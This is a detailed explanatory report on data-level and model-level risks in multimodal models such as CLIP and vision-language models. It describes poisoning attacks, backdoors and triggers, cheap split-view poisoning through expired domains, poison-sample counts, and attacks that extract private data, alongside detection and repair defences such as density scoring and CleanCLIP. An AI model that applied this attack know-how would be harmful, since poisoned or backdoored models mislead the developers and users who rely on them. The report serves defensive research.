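# Data-level and model-level trustworthiness risks in multimodal models: what goes wrong in training and at inference, and how to detect it

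## What are data-level and model-level risks?

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, most often images and text. It may caption a photograph, answer a question about a medical scan or generate a picture from a written description. Data-level risks start in the data the model learns from. For example, someone may plant misleading samples there, or the model may retain a private photograph too closely. Model-level risks arise later, when the finished model handles an input. Someone may alter an image to fool it, or an ordinary request may draw a prejudiced answer. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction and presents ConceptLens, a framework that applies one detector to both kinds of risk.

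### How developers make a multimodal model, and how people use it

Pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) using a very large and general collection of examples. For images and text, each example pairs a picture with the words that appeared beside it on a web page. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) puts the usual scale at millions or billions of pairs. The best-known case is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pairs for its training set by searching public internet sources for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) still describes training on such large, noisy collections as the dominant way to obtain general-purpose visual models.

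The text paired with images online is often noisy. Radford and colleagues found that many of the "titles" in an older collection of 100 million photographs were file names generated by cameras. When they kept only the photographs with a title or description in natural English, about 15 million remained. Developers have since added captions written by other models. *TIPSv2* (2026), for example, builds on an encoder that learns from both machine-written captions and alt-text, the descriptions that web pages attach to images. Developers also use one trained model to choose the data for the next. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) points out that LAION, a public collection on which researchers have trained open versions of CLIP, relies on the original CLIP as a filter. People can't check 400 million pairs one by one, so the checking is largely automatic, and a flaw in the filter can affect every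 model trained on the data it selects.

Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to fit it to a task or teach it to follow instructions. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe pretraining followed by fine-tuning as the common pattern for generative models of images, text and audio, including multimodal models. They add that one organisation often collects the data, another trains the model and a third builds the application. The firm that offers the application to customers may therefore know very little about the data used to train the model.

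In a hypothetical example, an insurer wants an assistant that judges photographs of car damage. It obtains a ready-made model and fine-tunes it on 50,000 old claims, each consisting of a photograph and a human assessor's verdict. These steps belong to the training phase, in which a model learns its parameters from data. Once the assistant is open to customers, one of them uploads a photograph and asks what the repair will involve, and the assistant answers "dented rear door, repair rather than replace". This is the inference phase, in which the model is in use and its parameters no longer change.

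### Three kinds of model

Most evidence about these risks comes from three kinds of multimodal model, and a finding about one kind may not hold for the others. *SoK* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field and classifies models by their inputs and outputs. Its classification also includes models that turn audio into text.

CLIP is an image-text encoder. It turns an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers that a user can compare with other lists, but it doesn't generate text or images. To classify a photograph, the user encodes it and the names of the candidate classes ("a dog", "an aeroplane"), then picks the name whose numbers are closest to the photograph's. With this method, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training examples.

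A vision-language model, such as the insurer's assistant, reads images and text and answers in text. Vo describes three parts. A visual encoder cuts the photograph into small squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers. A language model processes the customer's question and produces the reply piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it. A fusion mechanism connects the two, so the language model can use the encoder's numbers as it produces the reply. An error in the visual encoder can therefore pass through the fusion mechanism and lead to a fluent but wrong sentence.

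Text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, generate pictures from text, and most current ones use diffusion. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (Han, Mubarak and colleagues, 2025) explains that in training, the developer gradually adds random noise to pictures, and the model learns to remove it. In use, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, with the user's text steering each step toward a matching picture. Developers often use an existing encoder like CLIP to convert the text into the numbers the model needs. Such encoders matter beyond their direct uses because they also filter training data, process images for other models and, as later evidence will show, are a major part of detectors.

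### Embeddings and image-text similarity

An encoder turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. A good encoder gives similar inputs similar embeddings. An image-text encoder does this across both kinds of data, so the embedding of a photograph of a dented door is close to that of the words "a dented door".

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, it is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths:

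cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means a closer match. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries (ConceptLens compares lists of 256), but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the encoder gives a photograph of a car with a dented door the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and gives three captions the embeddings below. All the numbers are invented, and each embedding is a vector of length 1, so we can skip dividing by the lengths.

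| Caption | Embedding | Similarity to the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| "a car with a dented door" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 |
| "a car in perfect condition" | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.0 = 0.80 |
| "a bowl of soup" | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × (−0.6) + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.00 |

Image-text similarity, which some papers call the alignment score, is the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and a caption's embedding. The caption about soup is easy to reject. The second caption is harder to reject because it still scores 0.80. The picture does show a car, but the caption is wrong about the only detail that matters to an insurer.

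Training produces these positions by matching images with captions. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Each batch has over a billion possible pairings, of which only 32,768 are real. The training program raises the similarity of the real pairings and lowers that of the others. For each image, it turns the similarities to the captions into probabilities by dividing each similarity by a small number called the temperature (0.07 at the start of CLIP's training), taking the exponential, and scaling the results so that they sum to 1. If the three captions in the table were the whole batch, the probabilities for the photograph would be about 91% for the true caption, about 9% for the "perfect condition" caption and almost zero for the soup caption. The program then adjusts the parameters to bring the true caption's probability closer to 100%, and does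 the same in the other direction, from each caption to the images.

This training task doesn't check whether captions are true. It treats every image-caption pair collected from the web as correct, which is why the content of the training set matters so much.

### Two flows and four risks

Chang and colleagues describe an AI system as a pipeline in which information flows from the training data into the model during training, and from an input to an output during inference. In their view, a trustworthy model keeps the content consistent as it flows. If someone asks for a picture of a kitten with brown eyes and white fur, the picture should have both, and a caption that a model writes for it should mention them. Chang and colleagues call such features concepts, and use the term concept shift when the concepts in a sample do not match those expected of it.

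Either flow can be corrupted. During training, manipulated or unbalanced samples leave errors in the parameters. At inference, the output depends on both the input and what the model has learned, so a malicious input can exploit an existing weakness. The level of a risk refers to where the fault originates, which may be far from where anyone notices it. For example, a bad sample can be in the insurer's claims file for a year before a customer receives a wrong estimate. Some risks, such as backdoors, do not fit this division. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors require control of both the training data and the later input.

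Two of the four risks belong to the data level. The first is poisoning, in which someone inserts or alters training samples to change what the model learns. At the insurer, a dishonest employee might label photographs of scratched bumpers "write-off", and the assistant would learn to overpay. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of poisoning attacks, from wrong labels, which lower overall performance, to backdoors, which leave ordinary performance intact and cause bad behaviour only when an input contains a chosen trigger.

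The other data-level risk is exposure of private samples, which can happen even when none of the data is false. A model sometimes retains a particular training sample rather than just the general pattern it illustrates, which is called memorisation. Someone who questions the finished model may then be able to tell that the sample was in the training set, which is called membership inference, or even recover part of its content. For example, one old claim might show a rare vintage car outside the owner's house. The photograph is genuine and the assessor's verdict is correct, but nothing else in the file resembles it. Chang and colleagues suggest that models come to rely too heavily on unusual concepts like this one.

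At the model level, an adversarial input is one designed to make a trained model err or break its rules. In the classic form, the attacker alters an input too slightly for a person to see and needs no access to the training data. For example, a claimant might upload a photograph of an intact door with its pixels faintly altered so that the assistant reports a dent. With models that answer in free text, the attacker may instead want a reply that the developer has forbidden.

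The remaining risk is biased or harmful output, which means answers or pictures that treat groups of people unequally or contain abusive or dangerous material. Suppose the insurer's past assessors tended to write lower estimates for cars in poorer districts. Two customers send photographs of identical dents, one taken in front of a villa and the other beside a tower block, and the assistant offers the second customer less, even though neither customer tampered with anything and nobody at the insurer intended the result.

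Of the four risks, Chang and colleagues mark only poisoned samples and adversarial inputs as intentional. Private exposure and bias can arise without an attacker, though an attacker may exploit them. In the insurer example, a snoop has to question the model to learn about the vintage car, but no one had to plant the photograph. Because it includes these two risks, the scheme is broader than that of Vassilev and colleagues, who divide attacks between training and deployment in much the same way but leave out flaws that cause failures without an adversary. It still omits some failures, such as hallucination, the confident statement of something false or unsupported, which Li and colleagues discuss and regard mainly as a matter of reliability.

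Faults are hard to classify by intent. Sun and colleagues note that engineers in fields such as aviation use "safety" for accidents and "security" for deliberate harm, but that AI researchers often classify clearly deliberate attacks as safety problems. (They also use "model level" more broadly than this report does, to include poisoning, and contrast it with a "system level" of agents, applications and memory.) Intent still matters to someone building a detector, because the dishonest employee and the claimant with the altered photograph can both try to make their work look normal, while the owner of the vintage car isn't hiding anything.

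### Detection rate and false positive rate

A detector examines samples and flags those it classifies as bad. The meaning of "bad" depends on the risk. A poisoned sample is false or tampered with, while a training photograph can count as bad because it is at high risk of exposure, even if nothing is wrong with it. A detector is measured by its detection rate, which is the share of bad samples it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of good samples it flags.

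Suppose the insurer screens 1,000 uploaded photographs, of which 20 are adversarial. These counts are invented too.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial photographs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest photographs | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The detection rate is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and the false positive rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Even with these rates, 49 of the 67 flagged photographs come from honest customers, because honest customers far outnumber dishonest ones.

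Neither rate means much without the other. A detector that flagged every photograph would have a detection rate of 100%, but also a false positive rate of 100%. Most detectors compute a score, and their operator chooses the cut-off, so changing it tends to raise or lower both rates together. With the captions in the earlier table, an insurer that flagged every pair with a similarity below 0.85 would catch the false caption, "a car in perfect condition", and keep the true one. A cut-off of 0.75 would miss the false caption, and a cut-off of 0.97 would flag both.

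## How does poisoned training data work, and can it be found before training?

To poison a model, someone has to get bad samples into its training set, and the model then has to learn wrong behaviour from them. Most early research assumed the first step was possible. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) found that an outsider could do it with very little money.

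### How bad samples get in

Most large public image-caption datasets are lists that pair web addresses with captions. Storage costs, privacy and copyright keep the maintainers from distributing the images, so each developer downloads them from the original sites, sometimes years after the maintainers compiled the list. An image may have changed in the meantime, and most of these lists include nothing that developers could use to detect the change. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits such changes split-view poisoning.

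The easiest way for an attacker to poison such a dataset is to take over an expired domain. When a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone else can buy the name and put a new picture at the old address. The caption stays the same because it is stored in the dataset's list of image addresses. In 2022, 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M and 1.51% of those in COYO-700M, another public dataset, were on expired domains. At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of the images in either dataset (about 40,000 in LAION-400M) would have cost at most $60 a year. That figure comes from Carlini and colleagues, though *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) cites their research for a cost of $10.

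A swapped picture only matters if someone downloads it. To find out whether people were still downloading the datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged requests for six months. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of earlier attacks by searching for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. In Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a dataset of 3.3 million image-caption pairs, they found one such domain, which belonged to a reseller and returned advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M. The search covered only attacks through domains that had changed owners, and it ended in 2022.

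Other datasets are snapshots of a site that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's moderators usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before they do will keep the bad text permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, though they expected limits on editing to keep the real figure far lower. They recommended that Wikipedia delay each snapshot and apply moderators' corrections before releasing it. They estimated that a one-day delay would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%.

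For image lists, the maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code computed from the file that changes if any part of the file changes. The developer then discards every download whose code doesn't match. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, adopted this after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. The check stops split-view poisoning completely, but it also discards pictures changed for ordinary reasons, because websites routinely resize and re-encode them. In 2023, 2.9 million of the CC3M pictures were still online, and only 1.1 million of them matched the originals. The check would have discarded about 62% of the available pictures, with no sign that any of them were malicious. A matching hash also proves only that a picture hasn't changed, so one that was bad when the maintainers first found it would pass.

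Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, and they are vulnerable mainly through the people who contribute to them. The insurer's 50,000 old claims came from its own assessors, one of whom may be dishonest. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note that developers often get such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of web poisoning. A fine-tuning set might also consist of preference data, in which each entry gives a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question. *DPOison-VL* (2026) tests the poisoning of preference data on four recent vision-language models from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families, altering the images by at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

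People can poison their own photographs to protect their privacy. *DP²-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defends against someone who collects a person's photographs from social media and fine-tunes a vision-language model on them to name the person, their belongings and their relatives. It invisibly alters the photographs before the owner posts them, pushing each one's embedding towards the opposite of its true position. A model fine-tuned on the altered photographs then learns little that carries over to unaltered photographs of the same person. A developer's filter would have to treat these photographs as poisoned samples, even though their owner has a good reason for altering them.

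### Why a few mismatched pairs are enough

CLIP's training program matches images with captions by minimising a quantity called the contrastive loss. For a batch of N pairs, the loss is

L = −(1/2N) × [ Σⱼ log( exp(sⱼⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sⱼₖ/τ) ) + Σₖ log( exp(sₖₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼₖ/τ) ) ]

Here sⱼₖ is the cosine similarity between image j and caption k, and τ is the temperature. The first sum compares each image with every caption in the batch, and the second compares each caption with every image. Each fraction is the probability the model assigns to the pairing listed in the dataset. The loss is close to zero when all these probabilities are close to 1.

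In the earlier example of the dented car, the model gave the true caption a probability of about 91%, so the image's part of the loss is −log(0.91), or about 0.1. Suppose a poisoned dataset lists the same photograph with the caption "a bowl of soup". The model gives that pairing a probability of about one in a million, and the loss is 13.8. Training pushes a listed pair together with a force proportional to 1 minus the pair's probability, so it pushes the false pair about eleven times as hard as the true one. A mismatched pair therefore has an unusually large effect on the parameters for as long as the model gives it a low probability.

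The program can reduce this loss by moving the photograph's embedding towards soup, the caption's embedding towards cars, or both. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) explains why the image embedding tends to move when the poisoned pairs share an image feature but have varied captions. Shifting the embeddings of many different captions would disturb all the clean pairs that use similar words, while shifting one image feature disturbs very little. If the feature is a small coloured patch that appears nowhere else in the data, no clean pair counteracts the shift. The encoder learns to associate the patch with soup and still handles every other picture normally.

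*CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) measured this shift using 500 ordinary photographs and a copy of each with a trigger added. In a clean CLIP model, the average distance between the embeddings of a photograph and its copy was 0.4, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 4 (opposite). In a model trained on poisoned data, it was 1.62. The copies had moved away from their originals and formed a separate cluster, which is what the most successful detectors look for. The poisoned model assigned about 99% of pictures with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class, "banana".

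### One image, one trigger or one concept

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misjudge one particular image, so the poisoned samples pair that image, or close copies of it, with captions that describe something else. At the insurer, the image might be a photograph of one car that the attacker plans to submit later. The model handles all other cars correctly, so testing it on ordinary photographs would not reveal the attack.

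A backdoor works on any image that contains the trigger, because the poisoned samples show many different scenes and share only the trigger and the subject of their captions. If the trigger were a certain bumper sticker, the model would give the attacker's chosen verdict for any car with that sticker. The captions are usually false, but in a clean-label backdoor the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures whose captions already name the target, so a person who compared each picture with its caption would see no mismatch.

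A third kind of poisoning changes what a model produces for one ordinary concept. *Nightshade* (2023) demonstrates this on text-to-image models and calls it prompt-specific poisoning. For example, if enough training pictures labelled "dog" carry the features of cats, a request for a dog may produce something like a cat. The attack needs no hidden trigger, because the word itself sets off the fault for every user who types it. This makes the damage easy to notice, which is partly the purpose in *Nightshade*. An artist who wants to deter unlicensed copying has no reason to hide the damage once the model is in use, and the paper's conclusion suggests that such tools could encourage developers and image owners to negotiate licences for training data.

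### How many poisoned samples it takes

In ordinary supervised learning, where each training image has one label from a fixed list, an attacker generally has to poison 1% to 10% of the samples, according to Huang and colleagues. Carlini and Terzis showed in 2021 that a far smaller share is enough to poison CLIP. They trained models on the 3 million pairs of CC3M and poisoned 300 of them, or 0.01%. When the trigger was added to an image, the models assigned it to the attacker's class about half the time. Targeted poisoning succeeded 40% of the time with just three poisoned samples. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary images.

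In those experiments the attacker wrote the captions, but someone who buys a lapsed domain can change only the pictures, because the captions are already in the dataset's list. Carlini and colleagues therefore tested an attack that replaced pictures whose existing captions suited its purpose. They simulated it by replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the set, in a private copy of LAION-400M. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. A second test tried to make the filter used with Stable Diffusion flag a harmless image as unsafe, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time.

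Evidence indicates that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their percentage of the dataset. When Carlini and Terzis kept 300 poisoned samples and varied the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, the attack worked equally well at every size. With 75 poisoned samples, it weakened only when the dataset exceeded a million pairs.

Souly and colleagues tested the same idea on a much larger scale, with language models. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of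 the training text. The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean samples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the result.

All of these were text models, so the figure of 250 doesn't transfer directly to images. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and a subtler one might need more samples. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. They didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Still, their results and those for CLIP are good reason to report the number of poisoned samples rather than a percentage. If the number an attacker needs stays fixed as datasets grow, there are more places to put the samples and more data for a defender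 to search.

Most experiments on vision-language models in 2026 concern fine-tuning. *Phantasia* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes the model answer a question the attacker chose about the picture, so the reply still mentions objects that are in it. In visual question answering, the attack succeeded 73.07% of the time with 1,000 poisoned samples and 73.27% with 3,000. In captioning, it succeeded only about 20% of the time with either number. The attack had therefore already reached its ceiling at 1,000 samples, and fewer may be enough.

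A backdoor can also fail because too little of the data is poisoned. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that three standard backdoors in LLaVA-7B, an open vision-language model, had no effect when 0.1% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. Poisoning 0.01% is enough for CLIP, but fine-tuning sets are small, so the same percentage amounts to fewer samples. In the insurer's file of 50,000 claims, 0.1% would be only 50 samples, fewer than the number that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

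Poisoned samples can also make a model reveal other people's data. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), the attacker chose 100 private samples from a training set of 200,000 and added 100 poisoned samples for each, about 10,000 in total. This is a far larger share of the data than a backdoor in CLIP needs. In three vision-language models, the attack raised the extraction rate for private content from between 1% and 7% to 98%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks.

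### Looking for mismatches and unusual losses

Li and colleagues sort defences against poisoning by when they act. Before training, a developer can remove suspicious samples. During training, the developer can limit the influence of any sample that might be poisoned. After training, the developer can inspect the finished model, check its inputs or repair it. Removing samples before training is attractive because one cleaned dataset can serve every model later trained on it.

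The simplest filter scores image-text similarity, meaning how well each picture matches its caption, and the developer discards the pairs with the lowest scores. A photograph of a car with a caption about bananas should get a low score. The maintainers of LAION already filtered pairs this way with the original CLIP, but they scored the pictures when they built the list, so their check misses any picture swapped later through a lapsed domain. To catch those, the developer would have to score every pair again after downloading it.

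The choice of scoring model also matters, because an encoder trained on the poisoned pairs has learned to treat them as matches and gives them high similarities. SafeCLIP, presented in *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), tries to avoid this by scoring the pairs early. It sorts them into safe and risky after a short warm-up, before the encoder has learned the poisoned ones. Huang and colleagues tested its detector using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. The detector reached 83% on a small patch trigger but only 47% on a clean-label backdoor, where the captions are true and there is no mismatch to find. It did no better on a trigger made with a photographic colour filter (46%), even though those captions were false. The encoder may have had too little training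 at that stage to measure reliably how well captions match images.

Another possible sign is the training loss. In supervised learning, a model often learns a trigger faster than it learns real objects, so poisoned samples soon have very low losses. Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore flags the samples with the lowest losses, but this method doesn't work well on CLIP. Huang and colleagues measured an AUC of 28% on the patch trigger, so poisoned samples usually looked less suspicious than clean ones, and between 47% and 64% on the other attacks. They suggest that the contrastive loss is too noisy for this purpose. A pair's loss depends partly on the other pairs in its batch, and the batches change at random.

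Cognitive Distillation, also from supervised learning, looks for the smallest part of an image that is enough to produce the model's output. That part should be unusual in an image with a trigger. The method reached 97% on the patch but 49% on the clean-label backdoor, and took 11.2 hours to scan CC3M.

### Measuring local density

The cluster that Bansal and colleagues observed suggests a different test. A poisoned encoder places images with the trigger close to one another and far from clean images, but very few images in the dataset have the trigger. If the detector draws a random batch of 1,024 samples from a dataset that is 0.01% poisoned, a poisoned sample in that batch has a 90% chance of being the only one (0.9999 to the power of 1,023). Its closest neighbours are then clean samples some distance away, which have close neighbours of their own.

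The simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF, expresses this as a number. For a sample q, the k-distance is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. SLOF compares the k-distance of q with that of each of its k nearest neighbours o and takes the average:

SLOFₖ(q) = (1/k) × Σ [ k-distance(q) / k-distance(o) ]

Suppose k is 3, and a poisoned sample has a k-distance of 0.9. Its three neighbours have k-distances of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.45. Dividing 0.9 by each of these gives ratios of 3, 3 and 2, and their average, 2.67, is the sample's score. A clean sample with a k-distance of 0.3, whose neighbours have k-distances of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.3, has ratios of 1, 1.2 and 1 and a score of 1.07. A score near 1 means the sample's surroundings are about as crowded as those of its neighbours, while a much higher score means the sample is isolated.

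SLOF doesn't require class labels or knowledge of what the trigger looks like. It compares each sample with its own neighbours, so it also accounts for unpoisoned images of rare subjects, which lie in sparse regions where their neighbours are isolated too.

### How well density works

Huang and colleagues tested density-based detection on CC3M, using the 2.3 million pairs they could still obtain after some links had expired. They poisoned the set in ten ways, mostly with "banana" as the target, and trained CLIP models on each version. The image encoder was either ResNet-50, an older design, or ViT-B/16, which cuts the image into squares as most current models do. They scored each image against the embeddings of the images and captions in a random batch of 2,048 samples, with k set to 16. The table shows how SLOF performed on six of the attacks, with false positive rates given for a cut-off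 that catches 95% of the poisoned samples.

| Attack | AUC, ResNet-50 | False positives, ResNet-50 | AUC, ViT-B/16 | False positives, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.9% | 0.3% | 96.4% | 22.9% |
| Colour filter | 99.6% | 0.3% | 97.7% | 12.8% |
| Faint cartoon overlay | 99.9% | 0.03% | 88.4% | 62.7% |
| Three triggers, three targets | 98.7% | 4.4% | 86.2% | 56.1% |
| Clean-label patch | 97.1% | 11.2% | 71.5% | 79.1% |
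| Targeted poisoning | 99.96% | 0.1% | 98.5% | 5.7% |

With ResNet-50, the detector gives excellent results for most attacks, much better than those of methods designed specifically for backdoors. But on the patch trigger, a false positive rate of 0.25% means flagging about 5,750 clean pairs to catch about 220 poisoned ones. The detector is much weaker with ViT-B/16. The neighbour comparison is partly responsible, since plain k-distance did far better on the cartoon overlay, with an AUC of 99.7%. To get around the problem, Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 encoder and then training whatever model the developer wants.

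They also tested whether removing the flagged samples removes the backdoor. They ranked all the pairs with a refinement of SLOF that adjusts for the local geometry of the embeddings, deleted the most suspicious 10% and trained a new model on the rest. The success rate fell from 100% to zero for the patch trigger and from 95% to zero for the clean-label backdoor. The colour filter still worked 9.6% of the time, and the attack with three triggers and three targets worked 15% of the time. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed. For the patch attack, it went from 17.0% to 16.2%. One reason is that many of the deleted pairs were useless. The most isolated images included placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", still paired with the captions of the pictures they had replaced.

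Density can reveal poisoned data before a developer trains the final model, but the developer first has to train a disposable encoder on the suspect data, because the detector needs its embeddings. Training that encoder takes about 100 processor-hours, while the scan takes about one (15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors). An encoder that has never learned the trigger can't easily be used instead. In the clean model that Bansal and colleagues measured, a picture with a trigger stays close to its original, so its embedding probably wouldn't be isolated enough for the detector to find.

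#### The birthday cake in CC3M

Huang and colleagues ran the same scan on their downloaded copy of CC3M, with no poison added, and checked the highest-ranked images by hand. Several were nearly identical pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These appeared 798 times, in about 0.03% of the pairs, three times the share that their patch backdoor had needed. They resembled a poisoned set, although nobody seems to have planted them.

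To see whether models had learned the cake as a trigger, they searched for an image pattern that would make a model match other pictures to that caption. The pattern they recovered from their own model worked on 92% of ImageNet test images, and one from a public model, which the OpenCLIP project trained on a related set of 12 million pairs, worked on 99%. Such a search can find a pattern that fools a model even when there is no backdoor, so they repeated it with "a photo of great white shark" as the caption. The two resulting patterns worked on 45% and 13% of images.

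This is good evidence that the cake acts as a backdoor, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The search for the cake pattern started from a picture of the cake, while the searches for the shark patterns started from random values. Two shark patterns are also a small sample, and 45% is a high rate for a control. Even if the effect is weaker than it looks, the finding matters for filtering because a scan for poison can also find accidental backdoors.

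#### Where density fails

The method depends on poisoned samples being rare in each batch. When 10% of the data is poisoned, a batch of 2,048 contains about 200 poisoned samples, which become one another's neighbours and no longer look isolated. At that rate, SLOF's AUC fell to 63%. Raising k, the number of neighbours, to 256 made the neighbourhood larger than the cluster of poisoned samples and brought the AUC back to 99.99%. An attacker is unlikely to poison a tenth of a web-scale dataset, but a dishonest contributor to a small fine-tuning set could reach that share, and a developer who doesn't know the poisoning rate can't be sure which k to use.

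Clean-label backdoors are hard to detect because their images and captions match, so the poisoned samples are closer to clean images of the same subject. On a set of 12 million image-caption pairs, SLOF's AUC was 90% for this attack and more than 99% for every other attack tested. In general, any method that looks for unusual samples has more difficulty finding poisoned samples made to resemble clean data.

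The evidence also comes from small image-text encoders, which had about 17% accuracy on ImageNet and were trained on a few million pairs. Developers now use hundreds of millions or billions. Vision-language models that answer in text learn from a different loss, so the results for CLIP don't establish that poisoned fine-tuning samples would also be isolated in those models' embeddings. For these models, *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* describes a detector that runs at inference. It caught 97% of inputs with a trigger, even when only 1% of the training data had been poisoned.

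### Filtering or robust training

The alternative to removing poisoned samples is to train in a way that makes them less harmful. CleanCLIP, by Bansal and colleagues, fine-tunes a poisoned CLIP model on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs, about 3% of the size of the original training set. Alongside the usual contrastive loss, it uses a second loss that compares images only with images and captions only with captions. This loss pulls each image's embedding towards that of an altered version of the same image and pushes it away from those of altered versions of the other images in the batch. It does the same with captions and reworded versions of them. A trigger works through the learned link between images and text, and training on each separately weakens that link. After fine-tuning, the average distance between the embeddings of photographs and those of their copies with a trigger fell from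 1.62 to 0.57, close to the 0.4 of a clean model.

The clean data is essential. When Bansal and colleagues added the same second loss during pretraining on the poisoned set, the patch trigger still worked 91% of the time, compared with 99.9% without that loss.

Later methods were designed to make pretraining itself resistant to poisoning, without requiring a clean dataset. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) introduced RoCLIP. SafeCLIP, which divides training pairs into safe and risky ones, followed. Huang and colleagues compared both with their own filter on poisoned versions of CC3M. The table shows the success rate of four attacks after each defence, and the accuracy on clean images in the patch-attack test.

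| Defence | Patch | Clean-label | Cartoon overlay | Targeted | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95.0% | 75.9% | 100% | 17.0% |
| RoCLIP | 0.1% | 0% | 51.4% | 100% | 12.8% |
| SafeCLIP | 0% | 19.9% | 53.6% | 100% | 17.2% |
| Filter, then ordinary training | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 16.2% |
| Filter, then training with an added single-modality loss | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17.4% |

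Both robust methods stop the patch, the trigger researchers have used most. Neither has any effect on targeted poisoning, and the cartoon overlay still works about half the time. Filtering works against all four attacks. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced the filter, whose team also ran the rival methods. Its figures for RoCLIP don't fully agree with those in the RoCLIP paper, which reports accuracy similar to ordinary CLIP's when the model classifies images without further training. But a difference in settings probably doesn't explain the gap on targeted poisoning, which is between 100% and zero.

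Developers can combine the two approaches, as the last row of the table shows, but which they use often depends on what they have. Filtering requires the full training set and enough computing power to train twice, while CleanCLIP requires only the finished model and some trusted pairs. The insurer obtained its model ready-made and never had the pretraining data, so it can't filter it. It could repair a CLIP-style encoder by fine-tuning it on trusted pairs, and its own 50,000 claims are few enough for people to check a good part by hand.

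## How does a model leak its training data?

If the insurer's staff checked all 50,000 claims by hand, they might find the false verdicts, but they wouldn't learn which of the true claims the finished assistant could leak. The photograph of the vintage car outside its owner's house is genuine, so staff looking for poisoned data would have no reason to flag it. For the photograph to leak, it has to be in the training data, the model has to memorise something specific to it, and someone has to get that information out of the finished model. Researchers measure these three conditions separately, and evidence that one is met doesn't show that the next is.

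### Private material in a public dataset

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figures on what a public dataset contains. It audits DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from web pages archived between 2014 and 2022. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced the collection, called it "highly likely" that a set of this size contained sensitive data. The collection's curators discarded samples that automatic filters flagged as unsafe for work, and their download script blurs every face it detects unless the user turns that option off.

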